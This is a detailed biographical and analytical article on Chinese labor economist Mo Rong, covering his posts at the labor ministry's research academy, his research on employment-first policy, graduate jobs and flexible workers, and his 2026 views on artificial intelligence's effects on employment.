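# Mo Rong (莫荣): career, research and advisory work of a Chinese labor economist

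## Education, posts and the institutions he worked for

Mo Rong (莫荣) is a Chinese labor economist who has spent his known career in the research institutes of China's labor ministry. In April 2026 he headed the ministry's research academy, the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security (CALSS, 中国劳动和社会保障科学研究院), according to the author line of his *Youth can embrace opportunities in future job market* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily. The ministry has been called the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (MOHRSS) since 2008, when the government formed it by merging the personnel ministry with the labor and social security ministry.

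His posts matter because this ministry is responsible for employment policy. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2026 Li Zhong, a vice minister, announced an initiative to promote employment as artificial intelligence spreads. It also reports that Wu Liduo, a ministry official, said the ministry would write or revise more than 200 national occupational standards by 2030. An economist in Mo's position does research for the people who make such decisions but does not make them himself, and a senior title at the academy does not by itself show that the ministry took his advice.

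### The academy and its institutes

Much of the following account of the academy's early structure comes from *중국노동보장과학연구원 (CALSS)*, a 2003 profile by the Korea Labor Institute, its South Korean counterpart. The two institutions had signed a research agreement in 2001. According to the profile, the academy began in 1993 as the China Academy of Labour Science (中国劳动科学研究院) and changed its name in 1999, adding the word for social protection (保障). The name has changed again since, and English versions vary, so the academy appears under several names.

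In 2003 the academy was a public-interest research body under what was then the Ministry of Labour and Social Security. It took part in researching, drafting and evaluating policy, advised local labor departments and companies, trained managers, published books and ran exchanges with foreign institutes and international organizations.

It also managed four research institutes that belonged to the ministry:

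- the Institute of Labour Science, which opened in May 1982 and covered the labor market, labor relations, vocational training, employment and labor law
- the International Labour and Information Institute, which dates from 1989
- the wage institute, which opened in January 1990 and worked on pay, income distribution and labor standards
- the Social Insurance Institute, which opened in January 1994

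Three of the four institutes in CALSS are older than the academy itself, so it seems to have started largely as a grouping of institutes that the ministry already had. Mo directed an institute that carries the ministry's name and also held office in the academy. These posts could easily be mistaken for jobs with two different employers, but the institute is part of the academy.

Other people's biographies show the same double labeling. Song Xiaowu was once executive vice-president of the academy, and *宋晓梧简介*, a short CV from Tsinghua University, also lists him as deputy director of the Labor Ministry's international labour institute (劳动部国际劳工研究所). Jin Weigang, a later president of the academy, had earlier run the Social Security Research Institute "at" MOHRSS, according to *Jin Weigang*, an undated speaker biography from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai. So the institutes belonged to the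 ministry, and the academy managed them. This arrangement is certain only for 2003, some years before Mo became a director, but the ministry label on his own institute is consistent with the arrangement having lasted.

Mo's own paper gives his institute's name as 国際労働保障研究所, the Japanese rendering of a Chinese name meaning roughly "international institute of labor and social security". "International Labour Institute" is a convenient short form. The institute is almost certainly the 1989 institute under a later name, although none of these documents records the change.

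The institute's work in 2003 centered on the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labor standards. According to the Korea Labor Institute, staff studied ILO policy, helped prepare China's response to it, advised on which ILO conventions China should ratify, and tracked how ILO members apply and supervise the standards. The rest of the institute's work compared how other countries run their labor markets, settle labor disputes and organize social insurance. Its director would be expected to know foreign employment policy well and to deal regularly with foreign institutes.

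### Three terms of Chinese employment policy

Three expressions recur throughout Mo's work, and he has written about the history of the first two himself.

*Active employment policy* means government measures that help people into work, such as training, job placement and hiring subsidies, as distinct from income support for the unemployed. Mo and Yin (2024) date the Chinese version to a national conference on re-employment in September 2002 in their article on putting employment first, *坚持就业优先 促进高质量充分就业*. In the late 1990s, China had faced three problems at once: young people looking for first jobs, rural migrants looking for urban jobs, and mass layoffs at state enterprises. The first round of measures was mainly for the laid-off workers. A second round in 2005 covered more groups in town and country, and the Employment Promotion Law followed in 2007. The government expanded the measures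 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, under the name "more active employment policy".

The Chinese usage of "active employment policy" is broader than the international one. Mo and Yin also include macroeconomic policy for job-rich growth and some social security for laid-off workers, which many economists elsewhere would classify separately. So when Mo credits "active employment policy" with a result, the phrase can cover a good part of economic policy.

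The *employment-first strategy* is the policy of treating job growth as a leading goal of economic management. The Communist Party's proposals for the 12th Five-Year Plan set this priority in 2010, and the plan adopted the strategy by name in 2011. In 2019 the government's annual work report placed employment-first policy beside fiscal and monetary policy. Mo and Yin defend the priority by pointing out that the number of jobs a given amount of growth brings differs between countries and over time within one country, as does the Okun coefficient, which relates changes in output to changes in unemployment. They argue that if growth does not reliably create jobs, the government has to aim at jobs directly, for instance by assessing how a major investment or policy will affect employment before going ahead.

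*Skills mismatch* occurs when jobs go unfilled while people look for work, because workers' skills or expectations do not fit the jobs on offer. Chinese officials describe it with two phrases that translate roughly as "work with nobody to do it" and "people with no work to do". Mo and Li (2025), in *促进高质量充分就业*, an article on high-quality and full employment, describe it as a structural mismatch between the supply of and demand for human resources. In China Daily, Mo gave the example of the large number of graduates in law, foreign languages, accounting and finance, while employers look for people with practical skills for frontline jobs.

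"Skills" is a slightly narrow word here. Mo and Yin see unfilled jobs as the main form of the problem. Besides training, they want better pay and working conditions so that people will take the jobs.

### The posts he held

The evidence for Mo's posts consists of conference programs, author notes and one newspaper byline. Two of the programs come from the Northeast Asia Labor Forum, a meeting of Chinese, South Korean and Japanese labor institutes that began in 2002. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT) published both programs, one in *活気に溢れたシステマチックな人的資源市場（労働市場）の構築* (2009), on building a human resources market, and the other in *新しい就業形態* (2019), on new forms of employment. Another of his job titles comes from the author note to Mo and Ding in *産業構造調整の大卒就職への影響と対策*, a 2016 Japanese-language report on industrial change and graduate jobs.

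The dates in the table are dates on which a document shows him in a position. He may have taken it up years earlier.

| Position | Date attested | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, Institute of Labour Science, CALSS | 4 November 2008 | JILPT, Beijing forum |
| Director, International Labour Institute, MOHRSS | 2016 report, probably written in 2015 | Mo and Ding |
| Vice-president, CALSS | Probably autumn 2018; before 29 March 2019 | JILPT, Qingdao forum |
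| Research fellow, CALSS (a rank) | January 2025 | Mo and Li |
| Head, CALSS | 9 April 2026 | Mo, China Daily |

Mo was already active in the field before the first of these dates. In March 2002, six months before the conference that launched active employment policy, the China Labour and Social Security Publishing House published a report he edited on employment in China that year. He cites the report in a footnote to his 2008 forum paper, but the footnote doesn't include the post he held at the time.

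At the Beijing forum in November 2008, Mo was one of two deputy directors in the Chinese delegation, ranking below the academy's president, Tian Xiaobao, and its vice-president, Liu Xuemin. He presented the paper on China's public employment services. His institute, Labour Science, was the one that covered employment.

By the time of the graduate-jobs report, he had moved to a sister institute and become director, a post he took up after November 2008. The author note probably describes his position in 2015, because the report's latest full-year figures are for 2014 and its number of graduates for 2015 is still a forecast. His co-author, Ding Sai'er, headed a research office under him.

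The evidence for Mo's vice-presidency is the program of the 16th forum, held in Qingdao. JILPT issued the proceedings on 29 March 2019, and the forum probably took place in autumn 2018. The forums of 2002, 2003 and 2008 were all held in October or early November, and JILPT took about ten weeks to publish the 2008 papers. If the forum had met once a year from 2002, the sixteenth would have been in 2017, but the proceedings would then have taken well over a year to appear.

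In Qingdao, Jin Weigang gave the opening address as president of the academy. Mo chaired the final discussion and closed the meeting with the heads of the Korean and Japanese institutes. The program lists Mo as 副委員長 (vice-chairman), which looks like a mistake for 副院長 (vice-president), since it lists the academy's head as 院長 (president).

Two web pages from Tsinghua University's Entrepreneurship Research Center on G20 Economies give him the higher title of president. *Mo Rong, President of the Chinese Academy of Labor and Social Security*, dated 17 April 2019, briefly reports a talk on loans for entrepreneurs. The center had posted a similar item on entrepreneurship training under the same heading the day before. Within weeks of these dates, JILPT published a program that listed Jin as president.

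He was most probably still vice-president. The Qingdao program comes from a forum that the academy took part in, and it lists the two men together with different ranks. The Tsinghua items are only a few lines each under a photograph, and they count as one piece of evidence because they come from one office on consecutive days. Calling him "president" is also an easy mistake, because Chinese speakers commonly drop the word for "vice" when they address a deputy, and a translator who hears 院长 will write "president".

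Mo could still have been promoted between the forum and mid-April 2019. Jin's CEIBS biography calls Jin the current president, but it may well predate the forum, since it mentions his work for the National Health and Family Planning Commission, which China abolished in March 2018. It therefore can't rule out a promotion for Mo. Still, a promotion in exactly those months would be quite a coincidence, and a missing "vice" is a much more ordinary explanation.

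On this reading, Mo became head of the academy sometime between April 2019 and April 2026. The author note of January 2025 does little to narrow this range. In it, Mo and Li list him as a research fellow (研究员) of the academy, a senior professional rank that a president can also hold, as Jin did. The note also gives Li's rank and office but no administrative title for either author, so the omission doesn't show that Mo was not yet head when he submitted the article in September 2024. The article from earlier in 2024 gives only his affiliation.

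The China Daily byline of 9 April 2026 is the latest dated evidence of his position. It also lists him as a member of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. It is unknown whether he still headed the academy in December 2026.

### Education and honors

None of these programs, notes and bylines names a university that Mo attended or a degree that he holds.

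The author note to Mo and Ding lists two honors, without giving a year for either. Mo was a national-level member of the "New Century Hundred, Thousand and Ten Thousand Talents" project, a state program for leading researchers, and he received the special allowance that the State Council, China's cabinet, pays to selected experts. The note also describes him as a well-known employment specialist and as chief expert of the state-funded project on graduate employment that produced the report.

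An author note is close to a self-description, so "well-known" is weak evidence of his reputation. The two honors are more specific and show that the state had recognized him as an expert before he appears as vice-president. But they do not set him apart from his colleagues at the top of the academy. Jin Weigang also received the State Council allowance and held a national talent title.

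## Research papers on employment policy and graduate jobs

In February 2013, about two years before Mo and Ding wrote their report on graduate jobs, the Korea Labor Institute's journal published Mo's outlook for the Chinese labor market, *중국의 2013년 노동시장 전망*. He was already director of the International Labour Institute, and the byline gives that title. Mo (2013) argues on economic grounds that employment should rank above every other goal of economic policy.

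### The case for putting employment first

When Mo wrote, economic growth had slowed from 9.7% in the first quarter of 2011 to 7.4% in the third quarter of 2012, and he did not expect it to return to the old rate of about 10%.

Mo considers the question first in political terms, arguing that jobs are the basis of people's livelihoods and of a stable state. He then turns to economics, where employment is one of the four goals of macroeconomic policy, along with growth, low inflation and a balanced foreign trade account. These four goals are standard, and Xie (2003) had used them a decade earlier in an article on China's employment pressure.

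Mo then rules out the other three goals. He rejects inflation control because, he says, the 2008 financial crisis produced a consensus that fighting inflation above all else damages growth. Governments hold prices down mainly by limiting the money supply and wage rises, and both reduce consumption. He rejects the trade balance because foreign trade makes up only about a third of the economy.

The case for putting growth first is stronger, because China had done so for thirty years with great success. Mo considers investment, exports and consumption as ways to increase growth. Investment works fast, and he credits the 4 trillion yuan stimulus of the crisis years with 24 million jobs in two years. But fixed investment had reached 67% of GDP by 2009, and new factories need buyers for their products. He calls the future overcapacity a time bomb. Exports had limited room to grow. Consumption was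 weak because workers' share of income had been falling, and subsidies for rural households to buy appliances were a temporary fix. In his view, the lasting remedy is more jobs and higher incomes, so employment should come first.

Parts of this argument are weak. A trade deficit can force a government to change policy even if trade is only a third of the economy. Mo cites no economist for the post-crisis consensus, and his reference list consists of two sets of official figures and three of his own articles. He shows that investment is a risky way to get growth, but not that growth itself should rank second, and he favors jobs partly because they raise consumption and therefore growth. Ranking goals also means deciding which one takes priority when two conflict, but he doesn't discuss such cases. For example, closing a loss-making steel mill would raise productivity but put its workers out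 of a job.

Mo's conclusion was not new. Xu Jingyong, an economist at Xiamen University, had proposed "employment first" as the goal of macroeconomic policy in February 2003, and the government had adopted the strategy in 2011, so Mo was giving reasons for an existing policy.

The government later put employment ahead of growth, as Mo had. In 2020, it set no growth target because the pandemic had made forecasts useless, but it kept a target of 9 million new urban jobs. According to the transcript on gov.cn, the premier explained in 2021 that jobs bring income, which leads to consumption and growth. Mo reasoned the same way, but this argument was common in Chinese policy by then, so the similarity is not evidence of his influence.

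Mo lists five measures for carrying out the strategy:

1. Choose a form of growth that creates many jobs.
2. Develop the more active employment policy into a full system of measures.
3. Take full employment into account when setting the growth rate, and guard against unemployment when adjusting macroeconomic policy.
4. Keep raising spending on employment, from public budgets and other sources.
5. Treat employment results as a main indicator of development, and hold every level of government to job targets.

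None of the five has a stated cost or deadline. The last would probably make the most difference, because it would change what local officials are held accountable for.

His case for higher wages builds on the argument about consumption. Xin Changxing, a vice minister, had defined high-quality employment by criteria such as ample opportunities, fair treatment and harmonious labor relations, to which Mo adds pay. He is thinking mainly of younger migrant workers, most of them born after 1980. Nearly half wanted to settle in the cities, and 67.2% considered low income the biggest obstacle. He expects higher wages to raise consumption, help restructure industry by shifting demand, and give workers the money and time for training.

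This argument omits how employers would respond. By September 2012, 18 provinces had raised their minimum wages by an average of 19.4%, and 20 had issued guidelines for pay increases of around 14%. The economy grew by 7.8% that year and consumer prices rose by 2.6%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. Some employers facing such increases will hire fewer people, which is a serious drawback for anyone who puts jobs first.

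### The estimated gap of 13 million jobs

Mo expected a labor supply of 25 million people in 2013. He compared this with a total of 12 million openings, made up of 9 million new jobs and 3 million posts that retirements would leave vacant, which was 13 million fewer than the labor supply.

The 9 million figure is the government's target for 2012, as Mo says, and is a poor guide to how many jobs the economy creates. He reports 12.02 million new urban jobs by November 2012, already a third above the target. The full-year figure was 12.66 million. Xinhua's *Full text* (2013) of the annual plan report puts this at 3.66 million above target, which confirms that the target was 9 million. The gap is much smaller with the actual figures.

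| New urban jobs used in the sum | Openings, with 3 million retirements | Gap against 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 million (2012 target) | 12.00 million | 13.00 million |
| 12.02 million (by November 2012) | 15.02 million | 9.98 million |
| 12.66 million (all of 2012) | 15.66 million | 9.34 million |

Even 10 million may be an overestimate. Mo gives no breakdown of the 25 million, so it is unclear how many would have had no work at all without one of these jobs. Thirteen million is about 3.5% of the 371 million people who worked in Chinese towns and cities in 2012. If that many people had been left unemployed each year, unemployment should have risen quickly, but the registered urban rate was 4.1% at the end of 2012, the same as a year earlier. The registered rate misses many unemployed people, but it would have to miss a great many to hide a gap this large.

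Mo's own market data also seem inconsistent with a large surplus of workers. In the third quarter of 2012, public employment offices in 100 cities had 6.43 million openings for 6.10 million job seekers, or 1.05 openings per person. These offices cover only part of the market, so the ratio does not refute his estimate.

Clerical workers had only 0.71 openings each, while the three most sought-after skill grades had more than two openings per worker. Despite the record number of new jobs, 5.5% fewer unemployed people found work again in that quarter than a year earlier.

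Other observers at the time saw much the same mismatch. Huang Yanjie (2013), in *China's Labor Market in 2013*, described a shortage of migrant workers alongside almost seven million new graduates with poor prospects. The Development Research Center (DRC, 2014) wrote that job pressure had eased while problems of structure and quality had become acute. Mo discusses both the surplus and the mismatch, but the evidence for the mismatch is much stronger.

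### Why graduates could not find suitable work

Relative to their education, graduates were faring worst from this mismatch. Mo's next large project, which he led under National Social Science Fund grant 14ZDA068, studied graduate employment during industrial upgrading. Li Fujun and Meng Xuduo (2014) had surveyed the Chinese literature and found that studies of graduate unemployment rarely considered industrial upgrading as a cause. Meng later wrote one of the project's reports, and Li became a regular co-author of Mo's.

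Mo and Ding report the project's interim findings. They use "upgrading" to mean a move from simple, low-margin production to more complex work, along with the growth of services. In the long run, this should create more jobs for graduates. But the change in China was slow and uneven, so graduates entered the labor market before these jobs were available, and the firms that had modernized wanted skills that universities did not teach.

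The evidence comes mostly from other organizations. MyCOS, a Chinese research firm, surveyed the graduating classes of 2009 to 2013. Recruitment agencies supplied quarterly figures on posts and applicants from 2005 to 2014, the education ministry supplied graduate numbers, and the job site Zhaopin supplied data on competition for posts. The team also commissioned its own survey of graduates in 22 provinces and municipalities.

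Most graduates did find work. Six months after leaving, 91.4% of the 2013 class had a job, up from 86.6% of the 2009 class. But 34% of the 2013 class had already left an employer by then, and only 56% were satisfied with their work. Mo and Ding trace the trouble partly to numbers, since graduates rose from 1.14 million in 2001 to 7.27 million in 2014, and partly to three mismatches:

- **Subjects.** Universities choose which courses to offer by what they are able to teach. They produced too few nurses and architects and too many graduates in law, biology and e-commerce. Among the class of 2013, 69% of bachelor's graduates and 62% of vocational graduates worked in a job related to their subject.
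- **Abilities.** Employers wanted recruits who could do the job from the first day. MyCOS, using an American list of workplace skills, rated the class of 2013 at 81% of the level their jobs required.
- **Expectations.** Graduates wanted secure posts in government or state enterprises, preferably in big cities or on the east coast. Most of the available jobs were elsewhere, and only 43% said that their work matched their career hopes.

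#### The missing 1.58 million posts

Mo and Ding measure the shortage using the recruitment agencies' figures. The agencies had 2.690 million posts for 5.324 million applicants, a shortage of 2.634 million posts. About 60% of the posts required at least a junior college education. Mo and Ding apply that share to the whole shortage and estimate a shortage of about 1.58 million graduate posts.

But the 60% is a share of the posts, and the shortage also depends on how many applicants were graduates. Sixty percent of 2.690 million is about 1.61 million graduate posts. The shortage is 1.58 million only if graduates were also 60% of the applicants, about 3.19 million people, and Mo and Ding give no figure for graduate applicants. The shortage would be 1.05 million if half the applicants were graduates and 2.65 million if 80% were.

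Mo and Ding present the totals as figures for 2014, but their regional table for the fourth quarter of that year adds up to exactly the same numbers of posts and applicants. The estimate therefore describes a single quarter, and the underlying agency report covers only some provinces. The estimate shows that graduates outnumbered suitable posts at these agencies, provided they made up more than about 30% of applicants, but it doesn't measure the national shortfall for a full year.

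The direction of this finding is probably right. Japan's NLI Research Institute (2013), using Chinese ministry data, also found more graduates looking for work than jobs open to them, while the urban labor market as a whole looked healthy.

#### Five proposals and an American comparison

The proposals are to forecast demand for skills and adjust university places to match; to make the job market freer and fairer, partly by reforming the household registration system, which ties people to a locality; to improve public employment services and link them in one national information network; to persuade graduates to accept less prestigious jobs; and to better organize the government's support for graduates.

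Two of these points are direct criticisms of the authorities. In the team's survey, graduates gave some of their lowest marks to the career guidance and policy advice from public employment services. China had many subsidies for graduates, including loan repayment for those who worked in remote areas and low-interest loans for small firms that hired them. Mo and Ding call these policies scattered, complicated and poorly implemented.

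The proposal about attitudes is less convincing. Mo and Ding complain that many graduates lack the spirit to endure hardship. Yet 66% of dissatisfied graduates blamed low pay, and the report itself calls for action against employers who withhold wages or skip social insurance payments. Graduates who hold out for state jobs may do so because they know about these conditions.

Mo and Ding first propose labor market forecasting, citing mainly the example of the United States. They report that unemployment among Americans with at least a university degree was 1.8% in 1999, never rose above 3.0% through 2008, and was 3.8% in 2009. They credit mature forecasting with keeping these rates low by keeping courses in line with demand.

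The figures don't support that conclusion. They cover degree holders of every age, most of whom left university long before, so they are weak evidence about new graduates. The rate also moved with the economy, nearly doubling between 2001 and 2003 and rising sharply again in 2009, and nothing suggests that American forecasting suddenly got worse at those times.

A simpler explanation for the low level is that educated workers generally do better. Eberts, who wrote on the United States for the same 2013 issue as Mo, observed that the less educated had suffered especially badly in the recession, as in earlier ones. To credit forecasting, Mo and Ding would need to show that universities or students changed their choices because of the forecasts, or to compare the United States with a similar country that had no forecasts. Their comparison doesn't establish that forecasts would be useful in China,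 though they may be.

In a later paper from the same project as the interim report, Meng reported 7.95 million graduates in 2017 and still found a structural mismatch. Meng also identified a group in "slow employment" who needed attention.

### Flexible workers in the pandemic

*코로나19가 중국 유연고용 인력에 미치는 영향 및 대책* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2021) examines how COVID-19 affected China's flexible workers, who have much less protection than graduates. They are temporary, part-time and agency staff, the self-employed, and people who work through online platforms. Li Fujun, the lead author, and his co-authors Mo, Bao Chunlei and Chen Yun presented the paper to the Northeast Asia Labor Forum on 18 December 2020. The byline still lists Mo as vice-president of the academy, so he was promoted later than the confusing web pages of 2019 suggest.

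In their account, exporters that lost foreign orders kept their core staff, whom labor contracts protected, and cut agency and temporary workers. Restaurants, hotels and tourism businesses lost customers directly. Even over the eight-day national holiday in October 2020, after the worst had passed in China, domestic tourism revenue was only 69.9% of the previous year's.

Many people who lost their jobs turned to delivery and ride-hailing. This flexible work cushioned the labor market as a whole, but it left less work for each of the drivers and couriers already doing it. The authors estimate that a worker who used to get 20 or 30 orders a day was down to a little over ten. The number of flexible workers could therefore rise while their incomes fell, and a count of people in work would not show that loss of income.

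Li and colleagues nevertheless judge that the shock to China's flexible workers was controllable. They cite the reopening of factories and a national savings rate about 20 percentage points above the world average. The savings rate is weak evidence because it includes the savings of companies and rich households, so it gives little indication of how much a courier has saved. The paper has no income survey of flexible workers.

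The optimism was more justified for the labor market as a whole. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *China's Labour Market* (2021) also found a quick recovery, with most workers returning once China had contained the virus. But the depth of the slump is disputed, and Park (2021), in *코로나19 대응*, cites both the official urban unemployment rate of 6.0% for April 2020 and a rival estimate of about 20.5%.

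The authors want more support for very small firms and the self-employed, and more training for people who change jobs. They also want the law to recognize new forms of employment and set rules for them on working hours, rest, injuries and disputes. Workers would be able to pay for social insurance according to their income and keep it when they change jobs. This paper focuses on workers whom existing labor law barely covers, whereas Mo's 2013 outlook dealt mainly with how many jobs China needed and what they paid.

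### From re-employment to the employment-first strategy

In 2024 Mo returned to the employment-first strategy in a paper with Yin that traces its history. They start with June 1998, when the party leadership and the government ordered a re-employment program for workers laid off by state enterprises. The program set up re-employment service centers across the country and three layers of income support: a living allowance for laid-off workers, unemployment insurance, and a minimum income for poor urban households.

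According to the paper, each later stage, from active employment policy to the employment-first strategy, was broader than the one before. The 1998 program helped people who had lost their jobs because of economic reform, and by 2019 employment was supposed to shape economic policy.

Mo and Yin treat this history as a series of successes. They write that active employment policy solved the problem of re-employing tens of millions of laid-off state workers. The process was slow, however. According to Xie, 4.1 million people laid off by state enterprises still had no job at the end of 2002, more than four years after the re-employment program began. Mo and Yin do not estimate how many found work because of the policy and how many because the economy was booming.

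Their main statistic for the years since 2012, a rise in urban employment from 370 million to 470 million by 2023, has a similar weakness. They list this rise among the historic achievements of the period, but they also report that the urban share of all employment rose from 48.9% to 63.5%. Together, these figures imply that total employment fell from about 757 million to about 740 million. The extra 100 million urban workers reflect large-scale migration from the countryside, probably into better-paid work, but not a rise in the number of Chinese people with jobs.

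Mo and Yin argue in the article that growth does not reliably create jobs, and add that its effect on employment in China was starting to weaken. They also return to the 2013 argument about inflation, now claiming that Western governments made stable prices their only goal from the 1980s until the 2008 crisis. This is too sweeping, because US law has required the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices since 1977. Mo had become less critical of growth. In 2013 he questioned whether it should still come first, but in 2024 he and Yin call development the root of solving the employment problem.

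Most of the article, however, explains the leadership's position. It appeared in a journal column for studying Xi Jinping's statements on employment and opens with a speech Xi gave to the Politburo in May 2024. Mo and Yin take the goals from Xi, explain why they are right and list what officials should do. They acknowledge problems, such as barriers to moving between regions and gaps in the law on flexible work, but do not call any policy a failure. The article has no reference list and does not test whether any measure worked. The 2025 article by Mo and Li is the same kind of article, and its proposals are based on Xi's speech, according to the abstract.

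The academy's researchers could be much blunter in other settings. JILPT's *China Facing Employment Risks in the Process of Structural Adjustment* (2016) reports that at the 2015 forum Huang Xiangmin, a junior colleague of Mo's, blamed local governments for wasteful investment that had left industry with too much capacity. Mo's own criticism of graduate policy dates from the same period. The 2024 article appeared in a column devoted to the general secretary's speeches, which leaves little room for such criticism, so it is a better guide to official policy than to Mo's own view of it.

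The article mentions artificial intelligence once, alongside digital technology and the shift to a low-carbon economy. Mo and Yin want the government to increase the number of jobs these changes create, limit the number they eliminate and help workers move between industries.

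## Advisory roles and public statements, including on artificial intelligence

### Briefing the Politburo and sitting in the CPPCC

Mo spoke to the Politburo, the small group of officials at the top of the Communist Party, on 27 May 2024, at the session where Xi gave his speech on employment. It was one of the "collective study sessions" that the Politburo holds from time to time, in which an outside academic or government expert explains a subject. Xinhua (2024), in *习近平在中共中央政治局第十四次集体学习时强调 促进高质量充分就业*, reports that Mo gave a presentation and made recommendations, the members discussed them, and Xi spoke afterwards.

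Few labor economists get such an audience, but speaking to it isn't evidence that Mo changed policy. Xinhua does not report what he recommended. Xi called for officials to assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and for an "employment-friendly" mode of development. Some of this may have come from Mo, but it is just as possible that both men were working from positions the party had already settled, since a speech of that length was presumably drafted before the session.

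The report and Xinhua's *China to beef up efforts to bolster youth employment* (11 March 2024) both call Mo president of the academy. He was still vice-president in December 2020, so he was promoted between then and March 2024.

Mo's seat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) gives him a more regular platform. He belongs to its 14th National Committee, whose five-year term began in March 2023, but he joined earlier. A People's Daily round table from March 2018, *就业如何更公平更充分* (Ding Yiting and colleagues, 2018), identifies him as a CPPCC member and vice-president of the academy. That would put him on the 13th committee, which first met that month.

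Members of the CPPCC National Committee meet every March, discuss the government's work report and submit written proposals, alone or jointly. The CPPCC passes accepted proposals to the responsible government bodies, which have to reply but do not have to agree. The CPPCC National Committee (2020) has published a summary of a 1996 proposal, number 0272, in which seven members including Hu Zhaozhou asked the government to create jobs through service industries, encourage self-employment and improve employment services. The committee has more than 2,000 members, so a seat gives little influence by itself, but it does give an economist a formal route to the ministries and journalists a reason to contact that economist each spring.

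No numbered proposal of this kind is documented for Mo. His known suggestions appear in newspaper reports from the annual sessions. In 2018 he told People's Daily that the mismatch between graduates and jobs was harder and slower to solve than an overall shortage of jobs. He wanted better forecasts of the demand for skills, as he and Ding had proposed, and start-up policies for different industries and stages of a business. In March 2026, according to China Daily's *What they say* (2026), he suggested a database of employment information, "intelligent" service platforms, and neighborhood service stations that would put help within 15 minutes of job seekers. He may have filed these suggestions as a formal proposal or only raised them in discussion.

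The March 2026 item gives his title as chief expert of the academy's think tank, but the April byline lists him as the academy's head. He may have held both positions, or he may have given up the presidency by then and "head" may be a loose description.

The bylines and reports that give his titles do not list him as a member of any expert committee of the ministry or the State Council. His State Council allowance is not an advisory post.

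### Expert exchanges in Qingdao and at Tsinghua

As vice-president, Mo chaired the closing discussion of the Qingdao forum, which dealt with labor regulation and workers' rights in new forms of employment. JILPT's program lists six papers, two from each country. Meng Xuduo presented the academy's research on new forms of employment and entrepreneurship in China, and Tu Wei discussed how platforms were changing labor relations there. The Korean and Japanese speakers covered labor contracts, the sharing economy, independent contractors and social protection for platform workers. Mo gave no paper, and the program doesn't record his remarks. He later took up a closely related subject, the gap in these workers' legal protection, in the 2020 paper on flexible workers and his 2026 proposals on platform labor.

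The two Tsinghua talks were about entrepreneurship. In the one on training, Mo discussed the State Council General Office's Document No. 36 and the labor ministry's 2015 opinions on entrepreneurship training. The Entrepreneurship Research Center on G20 Economies reports his estimate that about 40% of young Chinese people had received entrepreneurship education, 60% of it organized by the government. If the 60% refers to people, about 24% of all young Chinese people had received government-organized entrepreneurship education. The center's item gives no age range, survey or definition, so "entrepreneurship education" could mean anything from one lecture to a full course. Mo also proposed ways to improve the quality of training, but the item does not describe them.

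The other talk covered guaranteed start-up loans, in which a public fund typically backs borrowers whom a bank would otherwise turn down. Citing recent investigations, Mo said that far fewer people were starting businesses out of necessity. According to the center's item, which gives no figure, the "return rate" on these loans was much higher than on commercial loans. This almost certainly means the repayment rate, because lenders would hardly earn more from a subsidized program than from ordinary lending. High repayment might mean that the new businesses were doing well, or that the funds were choosing safe borrowers and turning away the people who most needed a guarantee.

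### What he said about artificial intelligence in 2026

Mo made his main statements on artificial intelligence (AI) in January, April and October 2026. China Daily's *Targeted policies can help cushion AI job impacts* (2026) contains excerpts from an interview he gave to China Economic Weekly. His April opinion article repeats much of the interview almost sentence for sentence, so the two are better read as versions of one statement.

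In both, the job market's main problem is still the skills mismatch he had studied among graduates a decade earlier, with AI as an additional problem. Mo says that people first expected AI to take over repetitive work, and that many economists were optimistic. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, have since raised fears about both mental and manual work. He accepts that AI is already displacing workers and may affect a wider range of occupations.

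Mo also expects AI to create jobs, because it raises productivity and output and brings new industries. But in April he stresses that losses and gains differ in timing, in scale and in whom they affect. The losses often come first, and young people and white-collar workers may bear most of them in the short term. He names no occupations and does not estimate how many jobs are at risk, so later data could confirm or refute little of his forecast.

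Mo expects people who keep their jobs to work in collaboration with machines. He argues that AI could improve poor jobs by raising skills and pay and reducing physical strain and danger. Workers who use AI well may see their incomes rise quickly, and people in many ordinary jobs could also earn more. He writes that remote work and closer collaboration with machines will reshape labor relations and income distribution, but he doesn't explain how. An employer could just as well use AI to monitor staff more closely, or keep the gains from workers' higher output.

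The two versions differ on one point of policy. In January Mo suggested "phased and gradual replacement strategies" in certain fields, to balance technical change against the need to keep people employed. The April article omits this proposal and recommends only proactive planning, more sophisticated employment policy and better public services. Slowing replacement was his most controversial proposal, since some employers would postpone savings they could already make. He had not said which fields he meant or who would set the pace.

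He sounded more worried in *努力解决好就业这个最基本的民生问题* (Mo and Yin, 2026), which appeared on 1 October in Qiushi, the party's leading theoretical journal. Mo and Yin write that AI simultaneously replaces some jobs, creates others and changes the content of the rest. New jobs may require different skills or be in another industry or region, and education and training often adapt more slowly than technology. Pay for highly skilled work is rising, while workers with mid-level and low skills remain under pressure. They warn that without effective training and redistribution, more of the gains may go to owners of capital and highly skilled workers.

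That is a considerable change from April, when Mo emphasized that AI would help ordinary workers earn more. The two statements are compatible, since he could believe that workers will gain if policy is good and lose if it is bad. But only the October article mentions redistribution.

### The State Council's opinions on AI and employment

On 23 October, three weeks after the Qiushi article, Xinhua announced that the General Office of the State Council had issued "opinions" on AI and employment, a type of document used to instruct ministries and local governments. Xinhua's summary, *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026), lists 18 tasks in six areas. The table compares them with Mo's recommendations from earlier in the year.

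| Subject | Mo's recommendation in 2026 | State Council opinions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work | Develop new occupations and support industries that employ many people (October) | Develop AI occupations, AI-related start-ups and jobs in small firms | Agreement; the opinions concentrate on AI |
| Pace of replacement | Replace workers in phases in certain fields (January) | Slow or soften the displacement caused by AI | Similar aim; no method given in either |
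| Assessment | Assess the employment effects of major policies, projects and industrial locations (October) | Assess the employment risks of AI applications | Same tool, applied to different things |
| Training | Lifelong training that keeps up with technology (October) | A special AI training program, and joint training of AI specialists | Agreement; the opinions are more specific |
| Employment services | Job database, smart platforms, stations within 15 minutes (March) | Use AI in employment services; give more help to people changing jobs | Agreement on smart services; the local stations are Mo's |
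| Workers' rights | Regulate platform hiring and algorithmic management; insure against work injuries (October) | Adapt labor rights to human-machine work; improve social insurance for flexible workers | Broad agreement; Mo singles out algorithms |
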